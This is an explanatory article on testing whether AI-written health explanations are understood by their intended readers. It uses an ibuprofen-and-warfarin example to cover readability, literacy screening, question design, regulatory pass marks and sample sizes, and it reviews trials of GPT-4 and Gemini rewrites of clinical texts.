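# Testing whether AI answers are understood by the readers they are written for

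## What it means for an answer to fit its reader

Audience fit is the degree to which an answer's intended readers can understand it correctly, use it, and learn something new from it. Doctors, teachers and leaflet writers have long had to write for particular readers. AI systems have made the problem more pressing because a chatbot can rewrite the same answer for a patient, a student or a specialist in seconds, usually before anyone has watched such a reader read it. Most methods for checking audience fit come from health literacy research, which studies how people find, understand and use health information.

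### One question, two answers

Take the question "Can I take ibuprofen while on warfarin?" Warfarin is a drug that slows blood clotting. Ibuprofen is a common painkiller from the family of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs, or NSAIDs. The combination is not rare: according to Gomez Lumbreras, Reese and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Decision-Making for Drug-Drug Interactions*, almost half of patients on warfarin have some ongoing pain, up to 24% also receive a prescription for an NSAID, and anyone can buy ibuprofen without one. An answer for a patient might run:

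> Do not take ibuprofen while you are on warfarin unless your doctor has agreed to it. Together they make you more likely to bleed. For pain, take paracetamol instead, at the lowest dose that helps, and ask a pharmacist if you still need it after three days.

And for a pharmacist:

> NSAIDs are best avoided with warfarin if an alternative will do, because adding one roughly doubles the risk of bleeding, both in the gut and elsewhere. An INR in range does not exclude this risk, since part of it comes from platelet inhibition and damage to the gastric mucosa. If an oral NSAID is unavoidable, it should be given at the lowest dose for the shortest time, with a proton pump inhibitor and monitoring for bleeding.

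The INR blood test measures how slowly a warfarin patient's blood clots, and a proton pump inhibitor reduces stomach acid. Each answer contains three key messages that a reader must take away. A tester chooses them before any reader sees the text.

| | Patient | Pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No ibuprofen unless a doctor has agreed | Avoid if possible; bleeding risk about doubles |
| 2 | The reason is bleeding | A normal INR does not rule the risk out |
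| 3 | Paracetamol instead, low dose, ask if pain lasts | If unavoidable: low dose, short course, stomach protection, monitoring |

Published guidance supports the answers. The patient version follows the NHS's *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*, which also warns that taking more than four 500 mg tablets of paracetamol a day for longer than a few days may slow clotting further. That page has been overdue for review since April 2025, but newer clinical sources agree with it. The Anticoagulation Forum's *NSAIDs and OACs*, a note for clinicians updated in April 2025, discourages the combination and cites a meta-analysis that found nearly twice the risk of gastrointestinal bleeding compared with warfarin alone. The note also supports the advice on dose, duration and stomach protection.

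For bleeding elsewhere in the body, *Bleeding risk using non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs with anticoagulants after venous thromboembolism* (Grove and Schmidt, 2024) reports on a Danish cohort of 51,794 patients who took anticoagulants after a clot in a vein. Their bleeding rate was 2.09 times as high during NSAID use. For ibuprofen alone it was 1.79 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.36 to 2.36), so "roughly doubles" is fair. The sentence about the INR is based on how NSAIDs act. According to *Adherence to Guidelines for Avoiding Drug Interactions Associated with Warfarin*, they stop platelets from clumping, injure the lining of the gut and increase sensitivity to warfarin. Only the last of these effects would show up in an INR.

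### Four terms that come apart

Readability is how easily a reader can understand a text, but people often use the word for a score that a formula computes from the text alone. İlgen and Hattab (2025), in *Toward Human-Centered Readability Evaluation*, object to this usage and argue that readability also depends on the reader and the context. The pharmacist's answer above supports their argument, since it is dense for most people but quick for a pharmacist to read.

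Comprehension is what a reader can correctly state, infer or do after reading. Testing what readers can state and testing what they can do can give different results. *Patients Commonly Misunderstand Medication Instructions* (Lin, 2007) summarizes an experiment in which Davis and colleagues showed five labeled pill bottles to 395 patients at clinics in underserved communities and asked how they would take each medicine. Doctors rated 374 of the 1,975 replies as wrong, about 19%. The researchers also asked patients to count out a day's pills for one label, "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily", which uses plain words and requires only multiplying two by two. According to MDedge's *Literacy affects drug label reading*, 84% of patients could state the instruction, but even among those with adequate literacy only 80% counted out the right number.

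Health literacy is a trait of the reader, and *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions* (Maghroudi, van Hooijdonk and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes it from literacy, which is basic skill in reading, writing and numbers. Health literacy means using those skills in health care and, at its higher levels, being able to get information from conversations, apply it to new circumstances and judge it critically. The review cites an estimate that 46% of Europeans have limited health literacy, ranging from 29% in the Netherlands to 62% in Bulgaria. One test of health literacy has people pronounce 66 medical terms, while another has them answer six questions about the nutrition label on a tub of ice cream, so someone could do well on the first and badly on the second. Who is recruited for a validation limits what it can show. In the pill-bottle experiment,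 patients with low literacy had 2.32 times the risk of a wrong reply, so a test on graduates shows only whether an answer fits graduates.

Perceived understanding is how well readers say or feel they understood, and it is the easiest thing to ask about. In *Patient's Information Needs and Understanding When Reading Anatomic Pathology Reports* (Dissanayake, Moss and colleagues, 2025), 15 people read aloud mock laboratory reports on tissue samples and explained the terms. They got 48% of the terms they were confident they knew right, compared with 38% of the terms they admitted to guessing. The sample was small, but 13 of the 15 held at least a bachelor's degree, so poor general education is unlikely to explain the errors.

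Readers' confidence is still somewhat informative. In *Accuracy in Patient Understanding of Common Medical Phrases*, Gotlieb, Praska and colleagues (2022) surveyed 215 adults and found that the more confident ones were generally more likely to be right. This is compatible with the earlier result, because confidence can help sort better answers from worse ones even when it is far higher than actual understanding. A tester who reports that "90% of readers found this clear" is using confidence to estimate how many readers understood, and that estimate can be far too high.

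### The textbase and the situation model

Even a performance test can measure the wrong thing, and the psychologist Walter Kintsch has best explained why. In *Comprehension*, Kintsch and Rawson describe reading as work at several levels. The reader recognizes the words, combines their meanings into idea units, and links those units into a network organized by topic. The result is the textbase, the meaning expressed by the text itself. A situation model is a mental model of what the text describes, and to build one, the reader usually has to add information that the text leaves out.

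Their example is a passage about the heart. Blood flows from the upper chambers (atria) down into the lower ones (ventricles) through valves, which open in one direction, like trapdoors. A reader with a sound textbase can recite this and report that the passage was about valves. But to infer correctly how the heart works, including what happens if a valve fails to close, the reader must also bring to mind how the chambers are arranged, one above the other with the valve between them.

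The same gap exists for the patient on warfarin. "What should you do about ibuprofen?" is a textbase question, because the reply is in the first sentence of the answer. A different kind of question is "You have a cold. The cold tablets in your cupboard list ibuprofen among their ingredients. Would you take them?" The answer never mentions cold tablets, so the patient has to understand that ibuprofen causes the trouble whatever the name on the box, and needs that understanding to stay out of hospital.

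So the choice of question decides what a test measures. Wolfe and Bowdle (2024), in *Textbase and situation model representations as educational constructs*, suggest as a rule of thumb that multiple-choice, true/false and fill-in-the-blank questions often suit the textbase, while essays and open short answers often suit the situation model. They allow for exceptions, and *Generating Causal Relations in Scientific Texts* describes one, a test on a climate text that used true/false statements for both. Readers could judge "hydrogen is a greenhouse gas" from a single sentence, but they had to put several sentences together to judge whether sand can reflect the sun's radiation. The important difference between questions is therefore whether a reader could find the right answer by matching a phrase.

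Researchers, too, can write questions that readers can answer without understanding the text. The first experiment in *Mind wandering in text comprehension under dual-task conditions* did not find the expected link between wandering attention and poor comprehension. The researchers suspected their questions, because readers could have answered many of them by recognizing a word or phrase.

It is less clear whether the two levels always separate in the data. *Effects of Interactivity on Recall of Health Information* used four textbase questions and two situation-model questions, and a statistical analysis showed that all six measured the same underlying thing. The two kinds of understanding may rise and fall together in most readers of health information, or six questions may be too few to distinguish them. Either way, a report that "comprehension was 85%" means little without the questions.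 *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading* is named after the mistake of assuming that things with the same name are the same, and tests built on different theories of comprehension may well measure different mental processes.

### Four ways to miss

The most familiar failure is an answer that is too hard. Many patients given the pharmacist's version will not understand "INR" or "gastric mucosa". In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, some people who read pathology reports said they did not understand enough even to form a question. Readers at least tend to notice this kind of failure, and they can underline the words they did not understand.

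If the pharmacist reads the patient's version, she understands every word and gets full marks on all three of the patient's key messages, but she would have got full marks without reading it. The answer is too elementary to be useful to her. Wolfe and Bowdle describe an optimal zone of learnability, a balance of familiar and unfamiliar ideas that depends on what people already understand. A comprehension score taken after reading is not enough to locate that zone. The tester also has to find out what readers knew beforehand, by questioning them first or by questioning similar people who never saw the answer.

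An answer that reads easily but leaves the reader with the wrong idea is harder to catch. Gotlieb and colleagues looked for such cases by asking people at the Minnesota State Fair about phrases whose ordinary words mean something else in medicine. Flesch–Kincaid, a common readability formula, puts "Your nodes are positive" below fourth grade, though a score on four words may not mean much. A third of the respondents did not know that the phrase meant the cancer had spread. Only 21% recognized that an "impressive" X-ray is generally bad news, and more people connected an "occult infection" with a curse than knew that it meant a hidden one. Education made a significant difference on only two of the 13 phrases, in a sample where 65% had at least a bachelor's degree. The patient's answer about warfarin may have the same flaw, because someone who takes "bleed" to mean cuts and nosebleeds will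 not be watching for bleeding in the stomach.

An answer can be clear, suited to its reader, fully understood, and still false. One example is "Yes, you can take ibuprofen with warfarin, as long as you take it with food." This false advice uses short words and sounds like something a pharmacist would say. Patients will repeat it accurately and correctly apply it to cold tablets that contain ibuprofen. A test that measures only comprehension will give the answer top marks, even though more patients will be harmed if more of them understand it.

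Accuracy therefore needs a separate check by someone competent, against a source independent of the system that wrote the answer, before test readers see the answer. Skipping this check also makes the scores misleading. If the tester writes the answer key from the AI's text, the key will repeat the text's errors and the test won't detect them. If the tester writes the key from the medical source, readers who understood a false answer perfectly will score badly, and the tester will wrongly blame the wording. Simplification can also create errors. For example, cutting "unless your doctor has agreed to it" from the patient's version makes the sentence shorter and easier, but the sentence then contradicts any doctor who has weighed the risk with a patient and written a prescription.

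### Criterion and proxy

The criterion for testing an answer is how well its intended readers understand it, and other measures must be checked against that. Measuring comprehension directly requires recruiting readers, writing questions and taking the time to test them. People therefore use easier measures as proxies, such as a readability formula, a reader's own rating, or a score from a language model acting as judge.

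İlgen and Hattab accept that the usual automatic metrics are effective for comparing whole systems, but hold that they give no direct evidence that a text is clear to its audience. These claims are compatible, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a proxy correlates at 0.7 with comprehension scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and those scores vary from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The proxy's predictions for single answers will then miss with a standard deviation of 15 × √(1 − 0.7²), or about 11 points. Averaging over 100 answers from one AI system cancels most of the misses and leaves an error of about one point, which is small enough to tell which of two systems writes more comprehensible answers, unless they are very close.

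Suppose the pass mark is 80% comprehension and the proxy predicts 85% for a single answer. If the proxy's errors follow a bell curve, about one in three such answers is below the mark.

Even the average is reliable only if the errors are independent. If a system habitually uses everyday words in their medical sense, a readability formula will err in the same direction every time, and averaging won't remove the error. Proxies can also become less reliable when the texts are good. İlgen and Hattab cite a comparison of simplification metrics in which the one that agreed best with human judgments did much worse on high-quality outputs. Testers of current AI systems will probably have to distinguish mostly between texts of that quality.

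A hospital that wants to hand out the ibuprofen answer needs to know whether patients will understand that one text. Before approving it, someone has to test it on patients or know from earlier trials with real readers how often the proxy is wrong about similar answers that score near the pass mark.

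## How to design a comprehension test

A hospital testing the ibuprofen answer on patients has to decide who will read it, what to ask them, what to compare their replies with, and what score is good enough. Medicine regulators have published detailed instructions for all of this, because drug companies have to show that ordinary people can understand a leaflet or label. Most of these instructions also apply to AI answers. The main difference is that a drug company tests one fixed leaflet, while an AI system writes a new text each time someone asks.

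### Choosing the readers

Schooling is a poor guide to reading ability, so recruiting people who left school early is the quickest way to find weak readers but not a reliable one. *PIAAC. Proficiency in key information-processing skills among adults* reports results from a 2023 survey of adults' skills by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Of those who had not finished upper secondary school, 61% fell below Level 2 in literacy, the level at which people can find and understand information in a long text with some distractions. A recruiter who relied on schooling would misjudge the other 39%, as well as the 13% of people with degrees or similar qualifications who fell below Level 2. The US medicines regulator, the FDA, warns in *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) that education is not a reliable substitute for a literacy test.

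Schooling is an even worse guide to what someone knows about the subject. A physicist who started warfarin yesterday may never have heard of an INR test, while someone who left school at 15 and has taken the drug for ten years has had the test many times. A tester therefore has to ask about experience separately, with a few factual questions or just "How long have you taken warfarin?"

The European Commission's *Guideline on the Readability of the Labelling and Package Leaflet* (2009) advises companies to test leaflets on new users, people who do not work with documents, and people who find written information difficult, and to exclude doctors, nurses and pharmacists. The Commission reasons that a leaflet the least able readers can use will help everyone. That is sound for the answer written for patients, but the version written for pharmacists needs to be tested on pharmacists, with harder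 questions.

Three literacy tests are in common use: the Rapid Estimate of Adult Literacy in Medicine (REALM), the Test of Functional Health Literacy in Adults (TOFHLA) and the Newest Vital Sign. For *Up to a quarter of the Australian population*, Barber, Staples and colleagues (2009) gave all three to about 310 adults in the state of Victoria. The table shows their results alongside the test descriptions from *Low health literacy predicts decline in physical function among older adults*.

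| Test | What the person does | Adequate score | Australians below adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | Reads 66 health words aloud, one point for each correct pronunciation | 61–66 | 10.6% |
| TOFHLA | Fills 50 gaps in health texts from four choices each; answers 17 questions on numbers in labels, appointment slips and the like | 75–100 | 6.8% |
| Newest Vital Sign | Answers six open questions about a nutrition label | 4–6 | 26.0% |

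The same people took all three tests, but the Newest Vital Sign put nearly four times as many below its cutoff as TOFHLA did. Only 19.5% of eligible people took part, and they were better educated than the general population, so all three figures are probably too low for that population. This bias cannot explain why the tests' results differ. Barber and colleagues found the scores moderately correlated and concluded that the tests measure related but different abilities and set their cutoffs at different levels.

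A report that "20% of our readers had limited health literacy" is hard to interpret unless it names the test and the cut-off. REALM is quick, but it has people read words aloud, so someone has to be there to listen, and a person can pronounce a word without knowing what it means. The FDA accepts REALM or TOFHLA, and suggests TOFHLA when a label requires people to work with numbers, such as a dose that depends on a child's weight. REALM would be enough for the ibuprofen answer, which contains hardly any arithmetic.

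Any comprehension test needs enough weak readers to analyze as a group, and online panels rarely supply them, probably because the work is mostly reading. *Using Crowdsourcing Technology for Testing Multilingual Public Health Promotion Materials* recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and only 6–7% of them had less than a high school education. *Evaluating Expert-Layperson Agreement in Identifying Jargon Terms in Electronic Health Record Notes* used 270 workers from the same marketplace, and only two were in the lowest health literacy group and ten in the next lowest.

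Panel members may also use a chatbot to answer the questions. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones in mid-2025 and flagged anyone who admitted to using AI or who pasted in outside text in a suspicious pattern. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific, a panel aimed at academic researchers, and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm that flagged participants had used a chatbot, and they suspect that some of the Mechanical Turk participants who admitted to it were clicking at random.

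Participants who use chatbots could make an answer look either clearer or more confusing than it is. In Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67.4% of participants flagged for suspected chatbot use answered the comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. The researchers guess that people who used a chatbot for the written questions clicked carelessly through the multiple-choice ones. Using a chatbot for the comprehension question as well could instead raise scores, since all three chatbots the researchers tried answered it correctly.

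Researchers disagree about how common the problem is. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that others have exaggerated it, partly because a program acting alone would need a credible account history to get past a good panel's checks. One of the team works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Their argument is also weaker for people who get help from a chatbot, a problem they treat as separate and manageable.

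Testers working online can record keystrokes and pasting, and can ask participants at the end whether they used AI, promising that the answer will not affect payment. Blocking paste is less useful. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of the responses were low quality, such as "yes" to an open question.

Tests of patient information are usually better done in person. The European Commission suggests recruiting at community centers, patient groups and places where older people meet, and the FDA mentions shopping malls. An interviewer can also read the questions aloud, so that someone who understood the answer does not lose marks by misreading a question.

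### Turning key messages into questions

Each question should test one key message, and the tester should write down the acceptable replies before anyone takes the test. The European Commission considers 12 to 15 questions enough for most leaflets and advises keeping the session under 45 minutes. An answer with three key messages needs far fewer. For the patient's version, one question of each main type might be:

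- **Recall:** "Which painkiller does the answer suggest instead of ibuprofen?" The correct reply is paracetamol, under any of its names.
- **Inference:** "Is paracetamol completely free of risk for someone on warfarin? What in the answer makes you think so?" The correct reply is no, because the answer limits the dose.
- **What would you do:** "Tom takes warfarin and has a sore back. His sister offers him some of her ibuprofen. What should Tom do, and why?" He should not take it unless his doctor has agreed, because he could bleed.

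The inference question needs a trial run. Some readers will point to the advice to see a pharmacist after three days, and the tester has to decide whether to accept that as a correct answer. The advice might be a warning about paracetamol, or it might only mean that lasting pain needs checking. The European Commission recommends a pilot with three to six people, which is enough to reveal such ambiguities before they affect the scores.

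The question about Tom asks what he *should* do because the FDA advises against asking people what they intend to do themselves. A patient may understand the warning and still think that one tablet won't hurt. The answer to "What would you do?" depends on both understanding and willingness, and the FDA leaves behavior to separate studies in which people actually use the product. The European Commission wants participants to describe the action they would take. That is closer to what people will actually do, which is what matters in the end, but when someone gives a wrong reply, the tester has to ask why before attributing it to the text.

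If a question can only be answered "okay" or "not okay", half of those who guess will be right, so the FDA wants an open question such as "and why?" to follow it. The FDA also advises against multiple choice when the correct reply is "ask a doctor". That reply sounds responsible whatever the question, so people who choose it show little about whether they understood. If a patient says that Tom should ask his doctor, the interviewer still needs to find out whether the patient knows what the danger is.

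A question can also give away its own answer. "Tom turned down the ibuprofen because he takes warfarin. Was he right?" contains nearly all of the answer. So does a question that copies the text's wording, which is why the European Commission wants questions to use different words from the leaflet and follow a different order. Even in a different order, one question can give away the answer to another. The question about Tom suggests that ibuprofen and warfarin are a problem together, so the interviewer should ask it after any question that tests whether the reader knows this.

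If readers will have to do something with their hands, the test should have them do it. This matters most for weak readers. *Drug Labels Spell Trouble for Patients*, in Patient Care, reports that among the patients with low literacy in the pill-bottle experiment, 70.7% could state the instruction to take two tablets twice a day, but only 34.7% could show how many pills that meant. In a trial described in the review by Maghroudi and colleagues, McManus and colleagues asked 76 hospital patients how many tablets they would take and also had them sort five medicines into a pillbox covering 24 hours.

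Two people should score each open reply without knowing which version of the text the reader saw. They should also keep the reader's exact words because, as the FDA notes, participants sometimes choose the correct option and then give a reason that shows they misunderstood.

### Asking people who have not read the text

Readers may be able to answer even carefully written questions without the text, a problem researchers have known about in school tests for decades. In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, college students scored well above chance on reading questions from the American college entrance exam after the researchers removed the passages. The exam's makers then studied a revised version, and Donald Powers and Susan Wilson gave its questions without passages to 350 high school juniors. These students also beat chance, but did worse than students who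 had read the passages (Education Week, 1994). According to *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, the strategies students mentioned most were choosing options consistent with the other questions and using the questions to work out what the missing passage must have been about.

To find out which questions readers could answer unaided, the tester gives the questions to perhaps 30 people who are like the intended readers but never see the AI's answer. If 21 of them get a question right, the 95% confidence interval is 52% to 83%, so probably more than half of such readers could answer it without the AI's answer.

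If many people answer a question correctly without reading the text, the tester has to find out why. If its wording gives away the answer, the question needs rewriting. But many people already know that paracetamol is the usual alternative to ibuprofen, and a question they can answer from knowledge is fine. The hospital still needs to know whether patients end up with the right idea, so it can keep the question and report the scores with and without the text. If 70% answer correctly without the text and 85% with it, 85% is the figure to use for judging safety, and the text added 15 percentage points.

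Questions that readers can answer without the text also distort comparisons between readers. In the first of the SAT experiments, students with higher verbal scores were better at answering the questions without the passages. If the same holds for health questions, questions like these will raise strong readers' scores more than weak readers', and the text will seem to disadvantage weak readers more than it does.

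### Letting readers look back

In the European procedure, participants keep the leaflet, find the relevant passage and put it in their own words. The FDA likewise recommends telling people at the start that they may consult the label, without pushing them to do so at every question. This makes sense for a text that people will have in front of them when they need it. If the tester takes the text away, readers may answer wrongly because they misunderstood it or because they forgot it, and the tester cannot tell which from the score.

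It is less clear whether readers should be able to see a chatbot's answer while they are tested on it. A patient can scroll back to it on the evening he asks, but in a shop three weeks later he will probably rely on memory. *User Evaluation of the Effects of a Text Simplification Algorithm* describes a test that covers both situations. Readers answered questions about common myths on asthma or liver disease, then saw a text about the disease together with new questions, and finally answered the myth questions again without the text. Their answers to the new questions measure understanding, and the change in their answers to the myth questions measures what they learned and still remembered a few minutes later.

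When the same people answer the questions before and after reading, they will look for the answers as they read, so some of the gain in their scores may come from having seen the questions. A tester who can recruit more readers can avoid this by giving the questions to one group before reading and to a different group after reading.

### Choosing the comparison

You don't need a comparison text to test against a pass mark, which is why the FDA's label studies are normally uncontrolled. But anyone who claims that an AI system improves understanding has to say what they are comparing it with, and there are three usual comparisons.

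Comparing readers of the answer with people who read nothing shows whether the readers learned anything from it. This test is easy for the patient's version to pass but much harder for the pharmacist's, because pharmacists already know so much. Comparing the answer with the original text, such as a journal abstract or the clinicians' note on warfarin, shows whether the rewriting helped. This test can also be easy to pass, because almost any competent rewrite of a dense text will help a patient. The most demanding test compares the answer with a plain version by a skilled human writer. A hospital needs this comparison if it already has such leaflets and is considering replacing them.

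The tester should assign readers to versions at random and ask everyone the same questions. The key messages that the questions cover must come from the medical facts, not from either text. Otherwise a version that leaves out the three-day limit on paracetamol might not lose marks for the omission.

A hospital that wants to replace its leaflets may be satisfied if the AI's text is no worse. To show this, the tester has to name the largest acceptable loss, say 5 percentage points, and then show that the 95% interval for the difference excludes any larger loss. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a small enough study will find none between any two texts. If both versions have a true score of 70%, the test needs about 1,300 readers per version for an 80% chance of success.

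### Setting a pass mark

European law requires a medicine's leaflet to reflect consultations with the patients it is meant for, but doesn't specify the method. An annex to the European Commission's guideline gives the well-known pass mark as an illustration and allows companies to justify other methods and criteria. To meet this mark, 90% of participants must be able to find the information, and 90% of those must show that they understand it. That is 81% of all participants, which the Commission translates into 16 people out of 20. At least 16 must succeed on each question, though not necessarily the same 16, and companies may not average across questions. A leaflet therefore fails if half the participants misread the dose, even if all of them know what the medicine is for.

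Sixteen out of 20 is a weak basis for estimating how many patients in general would understand. A standard formula for small samples, Wilson's, gives the 95% interval as

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n the number of people and z is 1.96. With p = 0.8 and n = 20 this becomes (0.896 ± 0.200) / 1.192, or 58% to 92%. A question that only 70% of all patients would answer correctly still has a 24% chance of reaching 16 out of 20. Errors in the other direction add up over a whole leaflet. If 90% of patients would get each of 15 questions right, and the questions passed or failed independently, at least one would miss the mark about half the time.

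The rule makes more sense as part of a procedure for improving a text. The European Commission recommends testing a leaflet on about ten people at a time, revising it after each round, and stopping when ten people in a row give satisfactory results and ten new people confirm them on the same version. *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) summaries for the public* (2013) describes such a test, with 40 members of the public in four rounds of ten. Small rounds are good for finding faults. If a sentence misleads one reader in five, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that it will mislead at least one person in a round of ten. Small rounds are less good for certifying the final version, and results from the first ten of the final 20 people slightly overstate how well it is understood, because the tester stopped revising when those results looked good.

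The FDA leaves the target percentage to the company, which sets one in advance for each of the most important messages, based on how much harm a misunderstanding would do. The company meets a target only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above it. The FDA lists this August 2010 guidance as final, but like the European rule, it is not binding.

The two approaches can give opposite results on the same data. A score of 16 out of 20 is a pass in Europe, but it would fail any target a company could reasonably set for a serious warning in America, because its lower limit is 58%. Even 19 out of 20 would fail a target of 80%, because the lower limit is 76%. To have an 80% chance of clearing that target, a study needs about 110 people if 90% of patients really understand the message, and about 470 if 85% do.

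A hospital could sensibly revise the ibuprofen answer through small rounds of testing until readers no longer have trouble with it, and then test the final version on a larger group against targets it set beforehand. The highest target should be for the message not to take ibuprofen unless a doctor has agreed.

### How many readers a comparison needs

Comparing two versions takes more people than most testers expect. Suppose 70% of readers answer a question correctly after the old version and 74% after the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is about

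(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.74 × 0.26) / 0.04² = 7.84 × 0.4024 / 0.0016 ≈ 1,970

or nearly 4,000 people in all. The squared difference at the bottom is responsible. A rise from 70% to 85% would need only about 120 per group. Whether four points are worth the trouble depends on the scale of use: among a million readers, they amount to 40,000 more people who understand.

Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people needed, but not in proportion to the number of questions, because someone who gets one question right is more likely to get the next one right too. If each person answers k questions and the correlation between a person's replies is r, the number of people needed is multiplied by (1 + (k − 1)r) / k. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 0.28, so about 550 people per group would be enough. An analyst who treated the ten replies as independent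 would calculate that only 200 were needed. At this correlation, adding more questions cannot bring the number below about 400.

The average score over ten questions shows which version people understand better overall, but it can rise while understanding of the most dangerous point falls. A tester can use the average to compare versions and also set a separate pass mark for each critical message.

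### From a few answers to a whole system

Testing several texts on each reader reduces the number of readers you need to recruit. *Developing and user testing new pharmacy label formats* (2021) tested 12 labels on 40 people, with three labels per person, which comes to ten readings per label. Each reader should get AI answers on different topics, because anyone who has read one answer about warfarin knows more when starting the next. The analysis then has to account for similarities among replies from the same reader and among replies about the same text. Statisticians usually do this with a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates separately how much readers, texts and questions vary.

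The variation between texts matters most when the claim is about a system. Suppose that comprehension averages 70% across a system's answers, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between answers. A tester has 2,000 readers, each of whom reads one answer and replies to one question. If the readers are divided evenly among ten answers, the estimate of the system's average has a standard error of about 4.8 points, nearly all of it due to which ten answers the tester picked. Doubling the number of readers would barely reduce this error. With 100 answers and 20 readers for each, the standard error falls to about 1.8 points.

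A system can have a good average score and still give some bad answers. If a tester draws ten answers at random and all ten are good enough, the system could be failing on up to 26% of its answers, at 95% confidence. If the tester draws 100 and all are good enough, the limit drops to 3%. Both figures assume that the test classifies each answer correctly, which 20 readers per answer cannot guarantee.

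These calculations hold only for answers like those in the sample. The tester should draw questions at random from those patients actually ask, leave any typos in, and keep the system's first reply to each. If the tester picks the better of two replies, the result also depends on the tester's judgment. Rare but dangerous questions, such as what to do after a double dose of warfarin, may not appear in a random sample of 100, so they need a separate sample. If the developer changes the model or its instructions, the test has to be repeated with new answers and new readers, because patients no longer use the system that was tested.

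## What trials of AI-written explanations have found

Several research groups have given people AI-written explanations and tested what they understood. Readers usually understand more from an AI rewrite than from a technical original, such as a research abstract or a doctor's letter. It is much less clear whether they understand more from an AI rewrite than from a plain version written by a person.

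### Rewriting technical texts

*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials, run at Google. The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of the company's faster models, simplify 31 excerpts from six fields while keeping all the information. For each excerpt, they wrote two multiple-choice questions with five options each, without looking at the simplified version. Each participant read excerpts from one field. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read the original, the simplified version or both, and to answer with or without being able to look back at the text. They excluded anyone who reported a background in the field.

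Readers who could see the text while answering got 44.3% of the questions right with the original versions and 48.2% with the simplified ones, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). The gain was far larger for excerpts from biomedical papers, at 14.6 points (8.7 to 20.6), than for finance (5.5), aerospace and computer science (3.8) or law (3.5). Readers who could not look back at the text scored up to 9 points lower with either version, but simplification still raised their scores by about 4 points, so it does more than make answers easier to find on the page.

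The paper reports 4,563 participants, but its tables add up to 4,813, which also fits the 49,582 answers it reports. A more important weakness is the low scores in every group. Random guessing among five options gives 20%, so if everyone who didn't know an answer guessed, only about 30% of the answers on the original texts and 35% on the simplified texts reflected understanding. Guidroz and colleagues suspect that people on a paid survey platform hurried. Because the texts were assigned at random, hurrying cannot explain the higher scores on the simplified texts, but the scores are a poor guide to how many worried patients would understand such texts.

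The question with the largest gain, 38 points, was about what happens to the lungs in a disease that combines scarring with emphysema. The original text mentioned "emphysematous destruction of lung parenchyma", while the rewrite described damage to the lung tissue from emphysema and added that emphysema damages the air sacs. Much of the gain probably came from this added explanation rather than from shorter words. On some other questions, readers of the simplified text did worse, and the researchers could not tell whether this was due to chance or to the model distorting the meaning.

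The estimated gain for biomedical papers is based on only five excerpts and ten questions, so testing five other excerpts could easily give a gain outside its confidence interval.

In *A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT4-Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes*, Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested rewritten discharge summaries, which are doctors' notes about a hospital stay. Patients do receive these notes, and American patients have a legal right to read theirs. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 rewrite four notes for patients with low health literacy, one each on heart failure, pneumonia, stroke and a diabetic emergency. Each patient read two original notes and two rewritten ones, all on different conditions, and answered four multiple-choice questions about each.

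The average score rose from 1.9 to 3.1 out of 4, while reading time fell from 324 to 158 seconds. The gain in score was much larger than in Google's trial, but the two trials used different texts, readers and questions. The questions also covered the information a discharge summary is meant to give, such as why the patient was admitted and which medicines to take afterwards.

Only 553 of the 1,039 people who enrolled finished the trial, according to 2 Minute Medicine, a news service written by physicians, and those who dropped out were disproportionately Black and without a bachelor's degree. Everyone who finished had read both kinds of note, so the dropouts cannot have left one version with more capable readers than the other. They do weaken the trial's finding that the rewrites most helped Black and Hispanic patients and people with little health knowledge. That pattern may also be partly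 a ceiling effect, because someone who already answers three questions correctly after reading the original note can gain only one more.

Kumar and colleagues also chose the prompt that gave the most readable and complete rewrites, so their result applies to four selected texts. A hospital that gave patients whatever the model wrote first might see a smaller gain.

*Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* by Bert, Rosset and colleagues (2026) reports a similar comparison in Italy. The researchers wrote a realistic discharge letter, had GPT-4 rewrite it, and gave one of the two versions to each of 341 adults recruited through social media. The median comprehension score was 4 out of 5 with the rewrite and 2 with the original. Among 791 medical and nursing students, who read a longer letter, the median was 4 out of 6 with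 the rewrite and 3 with the original. The researchers assigned versions by whether a participant's age was odd or even, which isn't random but seems unlikely to have biased the result.

Missing data are a bigger problem, because about a quarter of the adults never completed the comprehension questions. The rewrite's advantage would disappear only if every missing reader of the rewrite had scored 0 and every missing reader of the original had scored 5, which is very unlikely. But both studies used a single pair of letters, so neither can show how well GPT-4 rewrites letters in general.

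The Italian rewrites would not have looked like improvements if judged only by a readability formula. On Gulpease, a formula for Italian in which higher scores mean easier text, the adults' letter scored 49.9 before rewriting and 48.6 after.

In *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients' Medical Comprehension*, Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026) tested 48 standardized patients, people trained to play patients for medical students. Each read an original German discharge letter and GPT-4's version of it, in random order. After each letter, they answered open questions in their own words with the letter still in view. Two clinicians who did not know which letter each answer was about checked the answers for safety-related points that doctors had listed in advance.

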